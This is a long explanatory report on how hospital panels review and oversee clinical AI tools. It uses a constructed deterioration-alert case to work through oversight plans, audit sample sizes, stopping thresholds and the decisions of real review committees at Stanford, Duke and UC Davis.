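| Executive Sponsor | Making sure this system meets requirements | Director of nursing |
| Accountable Supplier | Development of the system | An executive at the developer |
| Information Custodian | Governance of the data | Head of health records |
| Authorised Officer | Decisions within delegated authority | The executive who signs the state self-assessment |
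| Technical Oversight | Technical supervision | Chief information officer |
| AI Model Validator | Evaluating the system's performance | The analyst who ran the silent trial |
| Independent AI Auditor | Checking compliance with policies and standards | A team from another hospital |
| Clinician | The final clinical decision | The patient's nurse or doctor |

The list also covers the system's designers and users. Users have to stay within the approved use, complete any required training, keep checking the quality of the outputs and report incidents.

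The director of nursing, as a clinical executive, can sponsor a system that affects patients, but a chief information officer with no clinical post cannot. One person can hold several roles in a small hospital, though the auditor should not report to the sponsor.

The list does not include anyone with the authority to switch the system off during the night. The hospital has to add someone who does. For version A, this could be the senior nurse in charge of the site on each shift.

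### What the plan has to settle

The Victorian Department of Health requires the workflow around clinical AI to include mandatory review points, defined limits on use, a contingency process and monitoring for inappropriate reliance.

In version A, every page from the alert is a mandatory review point. The plan might give the nurse 30 minutes to examine the patient in person. It also needs a rule for unanswered pages, such as sending them to the nurse in charge after 10 minutes. The limits of the approval can come from the context-of-use statement.

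The plan should specify what the nurse sees. For version A, this would be the score, the readings behind it, the time of each reading and any missing inputs. Nurses should also know that only about one alert in five is correct. Knowing this could tempt them to dismiss alerts, so the hospital should test how this is worded in the pilot.

If the alert fails, the contingency process is for nurses to carry on with the existing warning score. A failure is hard to notice, because a broken alert sends no pages and the ward may assume it is a quiet night. The system could send each ward a test page at the start of every shift, and staff on any ward that did not receive one would report a fault.

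**Logs.** *Policy Cards* (2025), which proposes machine-readable rules for AI agents, gives a clinical triage example in which the log records the model version, the confidence score, the number of missing vital signs, the patient's age and the triage category, and the organisation keeps it for 365 days. Version A's log would also need the nurse's decision and the times of the page, the nurse's reply and the examination. It should include scores below the threshold, because without them the hospital could not investigate the 480 deteriorating patients a year whom the alert is expected to miss. In Western Australia, the State Records Act covers records that AI creates, and WA Health also requires health services to keep records of design, testing, evaluation and decommissioning.

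The Victorian Department of Health describes three tiers of training: basic education for all staff, training on the particular tool for those who use or oversee it, and further training for clinical or other high-risk uses. Ward nurses would need all three for version A. The plan should specify what happens when an agency nurse with none of this training is on duty, because this will happen often.

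**Incidents.** A single failure can require several reports. Suppose a server fault in a Victorian hospital silences the alert overnight and a patient dies after nobody notices their deterioration. Under the Victorian Department of Health's *Roles, Responsibilities and Escalation Pathways for AI in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026), the hospital must tell the department's incident team about a significant IT incident within the hour. If the death meets the definition of a sentinel event (broadly, unexpected death or serious harm not due to the natural course of the illness), the hospital must also report it to Safer Care Victoria, the state's quality and safety agency. If the fault was a critical cyberattack that significantly affected the system's availability, the hospital has 12 hours to notify the Australian Cyber Security Centre. It has 72 hours for an attack with a lesser but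 still relevant impact.

Hospitals in Victoria have no duty to report safety events that caused no serious harm, so the plan should require staff to record near misses locally. Staff may still not recognise a missed alert as an incident, because nobody knows that a page should have come. Each month, someone therefore has to compare the list of patients who deteriorated with the alert's log. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says that important safety incidents should be reported to the manufacturer, the responsible commissioner and the national service for learning from patient safety events.

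What the hospital must tell patients depends on which state it is in. WA Health requires staff to seek consent to the use of AI unless the state's consent policy makes an exception. The Victorian Department of Health does not require separate consent for AI that supports clinical decisions, provided it does not materially change the care, its risks or how clinicians make decisions, but hospitals must still give patients clear information that is easy to find. A notice on admission might therefore be enough for version A in Melbourne but not in Perth.

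### Measures that reveal failing oversight

Staff can stop doing the checks described in an oversight plan even when the plan looks complete. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. The hospital therefore has to monitor the reviewers as well as the system.

Late and missed reviews are the easiest failures to count. The triage example in *Policy Cards* sets a 15-minute target for the median time until a clinician reviews a case. A median is a poor safety measure because almost half of the cases can be very late without affecting it. Version A would produce about 300 alerts a month, so nurses could meet a median target while 149 patients waited for hours. The share of reviews that miss the 30-minute limit would reveal these delays.

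Review times can reveal that staff skipped a check. A nurse who closes an alert 20 seconds after being paged did not have time to walk to the bed, but may already have been there. Very long reviews are also worth investigating, since they may mean that the screen is confusing or the ward is short of staff. Managers should not set targets for faster reviews.

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is harder to interpret. In version A, a nurse overrides an alert by examining the patient and deciding that no further action is needed. Roughly 80% of alerts are false, so careful nurses would override about that many. If they overrode only 5%, they would probably be calling a doctor for nearly every patient flagged, to be safe.

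A low override rate has two opposite explanations when a system is usually right. In an invented example, two AI scribes have each written 1,000 drafts. The example assumes that doctors never introduce errors into a correct draft.

| Constructed example | Good scribe, attentive doctors | Poor scribe, inattentive doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong drafts that doctors correct | 9 | 9 |
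| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong drafts that remain | 1 | 81 |

To tell these apart, the hospital would need people other than the original reviewers to count the errors left in a sample of signed notes. Comparing doctors can also help. If one doctor changes 6% of drafts and a colleague with similar patients changes 0.2%, the hospital has good reason to look at both doctors' notes.

Each measure needs someone to act on it. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), which concerns software that looks for suspicious access to health records, pairs every control with an owner, an indicator, a limit and a frequency. For example, an operations manager checks each week that reviewers have protected time and a backlog of no more than two weeks. This format would suit version A, but the limits would have to be in minutes.

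### How many reviews to audit

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, they argue that monitoring should have known error rates under stated assumptions. A hospital can meet that standard for its audit of reviews with fairly simple arithmetic.

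Suppose a share *p* of all reviews are failures. The chance that one randomly chosen review is sound is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* of them are all sound is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The hospital wants a sample large enough that, if 5% of reviews were failures, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time:

$$0.95^n < 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

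The smallest such sample is 59 reviews. If auditors find no failures in 59 reviews, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%, because a rate of 5% or more would rarely produce a sample with no failures. Failures could still occur, and a 5% rate across version A's 3,600 reviews a year would mean 180 failures.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The auditors choose the reviews at random from the full log, including nights and weekends. Reviews that a ward manager picks out would not count.
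- The reviews are independent enough that the sample does not consist largely of one nurse's work on one bad night.
- The failure rate stays about the same over the period. A clean sample from spring is weak evidence about a short-staffed winter.
- The hospital defines failure beforehand. For version A, it could mean that the nurse came late, did not examine the patient or took no action despite clear signs of deterioration.
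- The auditors recognise every failure they see. If they recognised only 80%, the limit would rise from 5% to about 6.2%.
- The hospital does not keep drawing new samples until one comes out clean.

The sample also supports a claim only about reviews in general. About 12 of the 59 would involve patients who went on to deteriorate, and 12 clean reviews are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. A hospital should care most about these patients, so it needs to draw 59 reviews from this group alone to make the same claim about them.

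One failure does not prove that oversight is poor. Even if only 1% of reviews were failures, a sample of 59 would contain at least one about 45% of the time. A single failure in that sample raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 7.8%. The hospital could instead plan from the start to audit 93 reviews and accept up to one failure, which supports the same 5% limit. A ward with a 1% failure rate would then pass about 76% of the time, up from 55%. At 15 minutes per record, the larger audit would take about 23 hours.

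### Conditions of approval

The panel should approve a specific use for a limited time. The approval should include the context-of-use statement, word for word, as its scope. It should also have an expiry date, perhaps 12 months after nurses start using the alert, so that the sponsor has to come back with results. Without one, the alert would continue by default and someone would have to make the case for stopping it. The renewal meeting should take place well before the expiry date, so that a useful tool does not lapse because a committee could not meet.

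The benefit target must reflect local evidence. After the silent trial, the sponsor of version A can no longer promise timely reviews for 75% of deteriorating patients. Suppose the sponsor lowers the target to 68%, or 816 of 1,200 patients, and keeps the 65% threshold for withdrawing the alert. If nurses already reach the 700 patients the existing score finds, they would need to reach 116 of the 160 additional patients in time. The Victorian Department of Health expects services to compare results with the original objectives and to consider changing or decommissioning a system that does not meet them.

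Stopping thresholds are for problems that cannot wait for renewal. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes an interview question about what would cause an organisation's leaders to shut a system down. The sponsor should be able to answer with events and numbers. Some events should stop the system the first time they happen. In the triage example from *Policy Cards*, these include the software issuing a diagnosis by itself or triaging a patient without vital signs. For version A, they could include an unapproved software version going live, or a failure that leaves wards without alerts for an hour before anyone notices.

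Thresholds based on rates have to allow for chance. About 300 patients deteriorate every three months, and the alert flagged 60% of them in the silent trial. If the hospital suspended the alert whenever the quarterly figure fell below 58%, chance alone would cause a suspension nearly once a year on average. The figure would almost never fall below 50% by chance. A working alert may also lower the live figure slightly, because patients whom nurses treat in time no longer count as having deteriorated.

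Some changes should end the approval until the panel has made a new decision.

| Change | Example for version A (constructed) | What the panel would need |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | The supplier releases version 3.3 or the hospital lowers the threshold | A comparison with the old version on past admissions, and a new silent trial if the alerts differ much |
| New patients | The hospital wants to include the maternity ward | Local validation on those patients |
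| New use | Managers want to allocate beds by score | A new proposal |
| Less oversight | Nurses assess patients from a desk, or the hospital cuts routine observations | Evidence from a pilot that patients would be as safe |

The last row includes version B. Oversight can also weaken without anyone proposing it, for instance when a ward leaves two nursing posts empty. The plan should therefore set a minimum number of trained nurses per shift.

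Suppliers update software too often for the panel to reconsider every security patch. The hospital could run each update on a fixed set of past admissions and, if the alerts were identical, log it without a panel review. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends updating the monitoring requirements after model updates, changes in context and new signs of risk, and recalibrating thresholds at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly. For version A, the hospital should need the panel's agreement to loosen a stopping threshold during recalibration.

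### An oversight statement for version A

The sponsor could fit the main points on half a page. The details are invented.

> The director of nursing is accountable for the alert. When it pages a patient's registered nurse, the nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes and decides whether to call a doctor. If nobody answers within 10 minutes, the page goes to the nurse in charge. Routine observations and the existing warning score continue for every patient. The nurse sees the alert's score, the readings behind it, their times and any missing inputs. The hospital logs every alert score, including low ones, with the software version, the times of the page and examination, and the nurse's decision. It keeps the log for two years. Every ward has at least two trained nurses on each shift, and only trained nurses answer alerts. The senior nurse on site can switch the alert off at any time, and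 wards then use the existing warning score alone. A ward that receives no test page at the start of a shift reports a fault. Staff report errors and near misses through the incident system. The hospital tells patients about the alert on admission and excludes those who opt out. The clinical safety committee checks late reviews, review times, overrides and missed patients every month. Auditors from another hospital check 93 random reviews every quarter, plus 59 reviews a year of patients who deteriorated. The committee suspends the alert if the alert crosses a stopping threshold. Approval ends after 12 months, or earlier if the software, patients, use or oversight changes without the panel's agreement.

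### Clinical safety records and AI registers

In England, this statement would be only part of the paperwork. DCB0160 is the clinical safety standard for organisations that deploy health IT, and DCB0129 is the equivalent for manufacturers. NHS England's directory entry, *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), still listed version 3.2 of DCB0160, from 2018, as active in July 2026, while a consultation on both standards was open until 11 September. Health bodies must "have regard to" the current version. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, future versions will probably use newer legal powers that make compliance compulsory. An applicant should therefore check the directory before citing a version.

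Under DCB0160, a hospital appoints a clinical safety officer and keeps a risk management plan, a hazard log, a safety case report and a log of safety incidents. The half-page statement most obviously lacks the information that goes in the hazard log. One hazard for version A would be a nurse taking the absence of an alert as reassurance. The hospital would record the possible causes, the harm that could follow, the controls and the remaining risk.

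An AI register is an inventory of the systems that an organisation or a whole health system uses. According to *HSC AI Framework* (Simpson, 2026), Northern Ireland's health and social care system plans a central register of pilots, active systems and planned projects. Under the framework, organisations should also keep their own records of each system's purpose, data sources and performance. DCB0160 is not mandatory there, but Simpson recommends it as a structured approach.

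| Content | Version A's statement (constructed) | DCB0160 records | Northern Ireland's AI records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | In the attached context of use | Yes | Yes |
| Who oversees the system | Named roles and powers | Clinical safety officer and other responsible staff | Oversight arrangements |
| Hazards and controls | Controls only | Yes, in detail | Through separate risk assessments |
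| Incidents | How to report them | A log of each one | Not specified |
| Performance | Monthly measures and audits | No specific measures for AI | Metrics and evaluation results |
| Expiry and stopping thresholds | Yes | Not required | Not specified |

A hospital could have a good DCB0160 file and still not measure whether nurses review alerts properly. NHS England accepts that the current standards do not adequately address AI, and participants in its 11 focus groups wanted stronger monitoring after implementation.

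A hospital's own register should list the software version, sponsor and expiry date of every approval. The hospital can then find every ward that uses a model if the supplier withdraws it, and someone other than the sponsor will know when an approval is about to expire.

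## How a review panel judges the proposal

In most reviews, a coordinator checks that the proposal is complete, the panel chooses a light or a full review, and experts question the sponsor. The panel then refuses the proposal, returns it for more work, allows a pilot, or approves it with or without conditions. The hardest part is comparing the sponsor's four statements (intended benefit, context of use, influence on decisions and human oversight), because each can look reasonable on its own even when together they describe a system that could not work as promised.

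### Who sits on the panel

The Victorian Department of Health expects a health service to draw on ten areas of expertise to judge an AI proposal, either on the panel or through advisers: the clinical field that will use the system, consumers, executive leadership, staff training, cyber security and privacy, risk, law, ethics, IT, and data analysis. If the system uses Aboriginal data or may affect Aboriginal communities, the consumer perspective must include Aboriginal representation.

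In the constructed hospital, a core panel of five might be enough: a senior doctor, a senior nurse, a data analyst, an IT security officer and a patient representative. Ten permanent members would rarely find a time to meet, so the five could call in a lawyer or an ethicist when a proposal needed one. For the alert, they should also hear from a nurse who works nights on one of the wards.

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has a committee that oversees AI and other algorithms in patient care. The chief health information officer and the vice dean for data science co-chair the committee, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*. The members include the chief nursing information officer and a surgeon who helps run clinical operations. A hospital lawyer co-chairs a regulatory subcommittee.

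The sponsor should not vote, because they have already promised that the system will work. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model based on systematic review* includes AI developers among the recommended members of a governance committee. Developers can usefully explain how a model works, but they should leave the room before the panel decides on their own product. A head of IT should not decide alone, because that person can judge whether the software will run but probably not whether nurses can respond to the pages it sends.

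At Stanford Health Care in California, the hospital's data scientists and an ethics group called HEAL-AI assess proposals and write reports, and a separate committee of hospital and medical school leaders decides. According to Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, the ethics group also coaches applicants to make the strongest case they can. People who have spent a month improving a proposal may find it hard to turn down, so it makes sense for others to vote.

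### Completeness and the level of review

The checklist that Victoria endorses for its more demanding reviews comes from the Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre (an Australian research partnership), Macquarie University and the Melbourne hospital group Alfred Health. They tried the checklist on three real tools before finishing the project in March 2025. Digital Health CRC's *Governance of AI applications in health service organisations* lists these as clinical imaging AI, infectious disease surveillance and a tool for assessing who is eligible for hospital care at home. A second project is refining the approach at a health service in New South Wales.

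The checklist is part of the *AI healthcare governance framework*. Under this framework, reviewers first check that the answers are complete and clear, then assess each area, identify gaps, recommend next steps and decide whether the tool is acceptable. A coordinator can do most of the first step without taking up an expert's time. In the constructed case, the coordinator would return a proposal with no audit of how many deteriorating patients nurses already reach in time, however good its accuracy figures were. The coordinator would also check the declaration of conflicts of interest, which covers decision-makers as well as the project team and developers.

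A proposal then goes to the committee for formal review if the tool processes sensitive data, will run on the organisation's IT systems, or needs resources such as IT support. The scribe, the scheduling tool and both versions of the alert would all qualify, so these criteria do little to show which hospital systems need the most scrutiny. To distinguish between them, the framework suggests basic, targeted and full reviews, and lets each organisation set its own thresholds. In the constructed hospital, both versions of the alert get a full review because a wrong output could contribute to a patient's death.

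Applicants for a lighter review still have to provide evidence. Those who use Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) may have to supply a training plan, screenshots of the interface and a fact sheet for users. They also document changes to the model's inputs, its recommended thresholds or the decisions it supports. Every panel should probably ask for screenshots, because they are quick to provide and leave little room for vagueness.

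### Questions from the experts

Stanford requires a Fair, Useful and Reliable Model (FURM) assessment of every AI system proposed for deployment there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages. Assessors first examine the problem, the likely usefulness, the finances and the ethics. They then work out how to deploy the system, and finally how to monitor and evaluate it.

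To estimate usefulness, the Stanford team simulates the whole workflow, including how many patients the staff have time to act on. A model that correctly flags 20 patients a day adds little if the clinic can see only five of them. For the constructed alert, a simulation could show how many pages would go unanswered for more than 30 minutes on a busy night.

The ethics reviewers found problems that accuracy figures would not have revealed. One model would select emergency patients for an ECG to detect a severe type of heart attack, without greatly increasing the total number of ECGs. The reviewers asked whether this would make it harder for other patients to get one. Another model predicted which cancer patients would make unplanned emergency visits. Its training data came from people who had gone to the emergency department, so it might direct help towards patients who were already more likely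 to seek care.

HEAL-AI interviews eight to ten people about each tool, including its proposers, its users and patients, and aims to finish within 30 days. It also consults a standing panel of patients with some training in AI, who discuss questions such as how to balance false alarms against missed cases. The constructed hospital could ask its own patients how many unnecessary night-time checks they would accept for one more early warning.

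A statistician would want to know how the sponsor will measure the effect on patients. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US association of health organisations and technology companies, suggests a risk ratio for sepsis prediction tools. This is the rate of the outcome among patients exposed to the model divided by the rate among patients who are not. The sponsor of version A could not supply this ratio before a pilot, but should be able to say which wards would provide the comparison.

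### Comparing the four statements

Four statements make six pairs, and a panel can check each pair with one question.

| Statements compared | Question | Version A (constructed) | Version B (constructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and context | Does the evidence come from patients like these, treated in this way? | Yes, from the silent trial | No, nobody has studied patients on reduced observations |
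| Benefit and influence | Could the output produce the benefit with only the influence claimed? | Yes, if nurses answer pages | No, "support" alone would save no hours |
| Benefit and oversight | Has the sponsor subtracted the time for review? | Yes, about 600 hours a year | No |
| Context and influence | Do the stated users include everyone whose decisions change? | Yes | No, nobody sees the low scores |
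| Context and oversight | Is the overseer present whenever the system runs? | Yes, on every shift | No, a nurse sees a weekly list |
| Influence and oversight | Can someone stop a wrong output before it does harm? | Often, because routine observations continue | Rarely |

Sponsors most often forget their own oversight plan when they estimate time savings. Suppose a sponsor promises that AI-drafted replies will save doctors two minutes on each of 50,000 messages a year, or 1,667 hours. Under the oversight plan, doctors will check each draft against the patient's record. If the estimate left out this check and it takes 90 seconds, the saving falls to 417 hours. The sponsor then has to promise a smaller saving or admit that doctors will not do the check.

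A "support only" label contradicts the workflow if the system acts when nobody responds. The panel can check this by asking what happens to a patient with a low score at three in the morning. In version B, the system postpones the patient's next check without a nurse deciding to do so.

Evidence can come from the wrong patients even when the condition is the same. Suppose the alert's developer measured its 80% sensitivity in hospitals where nurses record observations every hour, while nurses in the constructed hospital record them every six hours. This difference alone might explain why sensitivity fell to 60% in the silent trial. Stanford's reviewers noticed a related problem in a proposal to screen for peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. One aim was to miss fewer cases among patients who were not white or male, but most of the patients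 the hospital would screen were white. The proposal still went ahead. This was reasonable because the model could help these groups even if they were a minority, but the hospital would have to report their results separately to find out whether it did.

Version A passes all six checks, but its numbers leave little room for error. The existing score and the alert together find 860 deteriorating patients a year, and the sponsor promises timely reviews for 816. If nurses come late or misjudge the patient in 5% of cases, they will reach 817, but at 6% they will miss the target. The sponsor's audit tests whether the failure rate is below 5%, so the hospital could narrowly fail both the audit and the target. The panel should point this out before approval so that nobody is surprised by a narrow miss.

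### What real panels have decided

Stanford's committee advanced two of the first six proposals to implementation: the screening for arterial disease and a tool to improve documentation and billing codes. Cost was the main obstacle for three of the others. The heart attack model would affect only about 150 patients a year, too few to justify the expense. The cancer proposal required full-time nurses to contact about 700 patients. The model to identify hospital-acquired sepsis had too high a cost of missed cases compared with the benefit of the cases it would find. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate a single model into a workflow.

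When the Stanford assessors do not recommend a proposal, they discuss with the applicants what would change their minds. The cancer proposal, for instance, might become affordable if it covered more types of cancer.

UC Davis Health, also in California, has approved a larger share than Stanford. UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee (AOC)* reports that the committee, which began in March 2021, had evaluated 20 models and approved 14, some on condition that a pilot succeeded. The difference does not show that UC Davis is more lenient, because Stanford's first stage can include ideas for which nobody has yet built a model, and weak ideas may never reach the UC Davis committee.

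Duke keeps a registry and evaluates systems at several checkpoints, from development or purchase through to monitoring (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022). The programme began adding prediction models in January 2021, and Bedoya and colleagues reported that it was managing 52.

### The decision on version A

The panel approves version A on condition that a pilot succeeds. Its main reason is the design: routine observations continue, the hospital has tested the alert on its own patients, and a senior nurse can switch the alert off at any hour.

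The benefit is less certain. On the original assumptions about how often a review helps, 16 of the 160 additional patients a year would avoid serious deterioration, compared with 31 on the developer's figures. Nurses would spend 600 hours a year on reviews, or about 38 hours for each patient who benefits. One-to-one intensive care uses that many nursing hours in less than two days, so the reviews would be worth the time if the assumptions hold. A committee like Stanford's might still hesitate over the cost of integration.

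In the pilot, a random half of the wards use the alert for six months while the other half continue as before. Each half should have about 300 deteriorating patients. If timely reviews really rise from 58% to 68%, the hospital has about a 70% chance of a statistically significant result, and somewhat less if patients on the same ward tend to get similar care. A full year would raise the chance to about 95%, so the panel should extend the pilot if the result is promising but unclear. The 12-month approval starts on the first day of the pilot, so an extension would not postpone the renewal decision.

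The panel also wants to know whether nurses treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. The hospital can run the alert silently on the comparison wards and look at the patients it misses, about 120 in each half. The existing score normally finds 29% of these patients (140 of 480 a year). If nurses reach far fewer of them on the wards with live alerts, the alert is probably distracting nurses from these patients. With so few patients, only a large difference would be clear.

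### The decision on version B

The panel refuses version B rather than returning it, because the main problem is the design, which better paperwork would not fix. The hospital would check 480 deteriorating patients a year less often, and nobody would approve the change. Adding a careful review of every low score could use up the promised savings.

A pilot would not solve this, because the hospital is too small to show that the change is safe. Of the 26,400 admissions a year that the model scores as low risk, 1.8% involve serious deterioration. To rule out a 20% increase in an outcome that common with 80% power, a trial comparing reduced with normal observations would need about 21,000 low-risk admissions in each group. Filling both groups would take roughly 19 months. Cardiac arrests and emergency transfers are rarer, so a trial that measured them would have to be larger. A 20% increase would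 also mean 96 more patients harmed each year, which the panel might not accept.

The panel gives the sponsor two options. The sponsor could redesign the system so that it only adds observations, with a new intended benefit. Or the hospital could join a trial with several other hospitals, under research ethics approval and with rules for stopping early. Western Australia's policy of reserving final clinical decisions for a clinician would have ruled out version B before the panel reached these calculations.

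### The cost of delay

Clinicians and suppliers often complain that review is slow. Stanford's team counted each stage of review as a separate assessment. It had enough staff to work on two assessments at a time and complete one a month, so each took about two months on average. If every successful proposal needed all three stages and only a third passed the first, 12 assessments a year would lead to two or three deployments, slightly short of the team's aim of three to five.

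Waiting for other approvals can take longer than the review itself. Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research*, report on a UK workshop that examined three AI trials across several NHS organisations. Some hospitals required an approved privacy assessment before they would complete the clinical safety assessment, while others required the reverse, and proposals could get stuck. Hospitals also used different forms and interpreted data law differently, so some suppliers and research teams had created a job dedicated to privacy assessments. One participant said it was easier to run a first trial of a new drug in humans than to evaluate an AI product that already had market approval.

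Workshop participants proposed an NHS-wide framework with the same named roles in every hospital. They did not expect the forms to become identical as long as each hospital carries the legal risk for its own data. They noted that the staff who approve data use take on personal risk and get little credit when a project succeeds. A hospital can make some improvements without waiting for national reform, such as running the assessments in parallel and naming one person to decide which comes first.

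Both delay and quick approval can harm patients. In the constructed case, each month's delay to version A would lead to about one avoidable deterioration, if the case's assumptions hold. Using version B would put 40 deteriorating patients on reduced observations each month.

### Hospitals without an AI team

Large hospitals also have an advantage in review because they can employ data scientists and have enough patients to test a model. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reported that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had used their own data to evaluate the models for accuracy, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals were more likely to do these checks if they had higher operating margins, belonged to a health system or built their own models. The shares may have risen since then.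 They also rely on hospitals' own reports, so a "yes" could mean anything from a thorough silent trial to a quick check.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and CHAI published common, voluntary guidance for hospitals, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It covers seven areas, including governance structures, continued monitoring of quality, assessment of risk and bias, and confidential reporting of safety events. A small hospital can use it to decide what to ask a supplier, but will still need somebody who can judge the answers. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) brought together leaders from ten healthcare organisations to develop practical strategies. IHI's *AI governance* (2025) notes that guidance was especially limited for organisations without dedicated AI teams.

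Hospitals can share much of the review work. Victoria allows smaller services to share a governance body with their neighbours or rely on a larger partner. Each service must still approve its own spending and clinical use, and assess privacy and cyber security risks in its own setting. Under the Australian framework, an organisation with few digital staff can divide a proposal among its existing committees, with one coordinator to follow up the replies. The framework's developers advise such organisations to focus on lower-risk or operationally critical tools.

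Small hospitals can also share data. A hospital one-tenth the size of the constructed one would have only 120 deteriorating patients a year, so it would need two and a half years to match the 300 in the silent trial. Ten similar hospitals could collect that many in three months, though they would have to check that the alert did not fail badly in any one of them.

### Long forms and weak answers

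The Australian checklist has 71 questions and allows up to 250 words per answer, so an applicant who used every word would write nearly 18,000. Few reviewers would read all of that carefully, and applicants would soon learn to copy answers from the last successful proposal. The checklist's developers anticipated some of this and recommend using an electronic form that hides irrelevant questions, linking to existing assessments, and regularly removing questions that do not affect decisions.

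*From Principles to Practice* reports that stakeholder workshops and trials on example tools showed the checklist to be usable, relevant and able to identify risks. This evidence is useful, but it does not establish that panels reach better decisions with the checklist than without it.

A panel can test its own form by giving reviewers the completed forms for versions A and B, without saying how the two differ, and checking whether they notice that only one version reduces observations. If they do not, the panel needs a better question about workflow, and adding more questions on other subjects would not help.

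### AI features that arrive in updates

A hospital might refuse an AI product and later receive a similar feature in an update to its record system. No sponsor would write a proposal for that feature, so the panel might never hear about it. The Victorian Department of Health also warns that staff may start using an approved tool for purposes that nobody assessed.

A contract can require the vendor to give notice of new AI features and let the customer opt out of them, and WA Health already requires both. A hospital with an older contract may have to wait until renewal to add such terms, but it can ask the vendor now for a list of AI features in the software it already uses. The hospital should name someone to read the notices, and keep new features switched off until the panel has decided what review they need.

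Under the Australian framework, major updates and significant changes at the supplier can trigger another review. It also suggests checking high-risk tools after three, six and 12 months, then every year, which may catch changes the supplier did not announce. The hospital can check only the tools it knows it has, which is another reason to keep a complete register. At Stanford, tracking every proposed system helped staff respond when California's attorney general asked about the use of AI in 2023.

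### Whether panel review improves patient outcomes

No known study links panel review to better patient outcomes. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations*, a scoping review with a search updated in March 2025, found 77 governance frameworks. Researchers had not evaluated whether any of them enabled safe and responsible AI. Only 15 included an oversight mechanism such as an AI committee.

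*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) applied narrower criteria and included 19 frameworks. All 19 emphasised multidisciplinary bodies, which shows wide agreement on who should review AI but not that the reviews work. On a seven-point scale for practical matters such as feasibility and resources, 17 scored three or less. Duke's framework scored two, and Waitematā's, from New Zealand, scored one. The scores are based on published material, so a panel may work better than its score suggests.

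The effect of review is hard to study because, if the panel rightly stops version B, nobody can identify the patients it would have harmed. Hospitals with panels also tend to be richer and better staffed, so a simple comparison with other hospitals would be misleading. A health authority could introduce panels at its hospitals in random order and compare serious incidents involving AI, although hospitals with panels might report more incidents because they look for them.

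A single hospital could at least publish the promised and measured benefit of every system it approves. If most systems fell well short of their promised benefit, the panel would have good reason to demand stronger evidence from the next sponsor.
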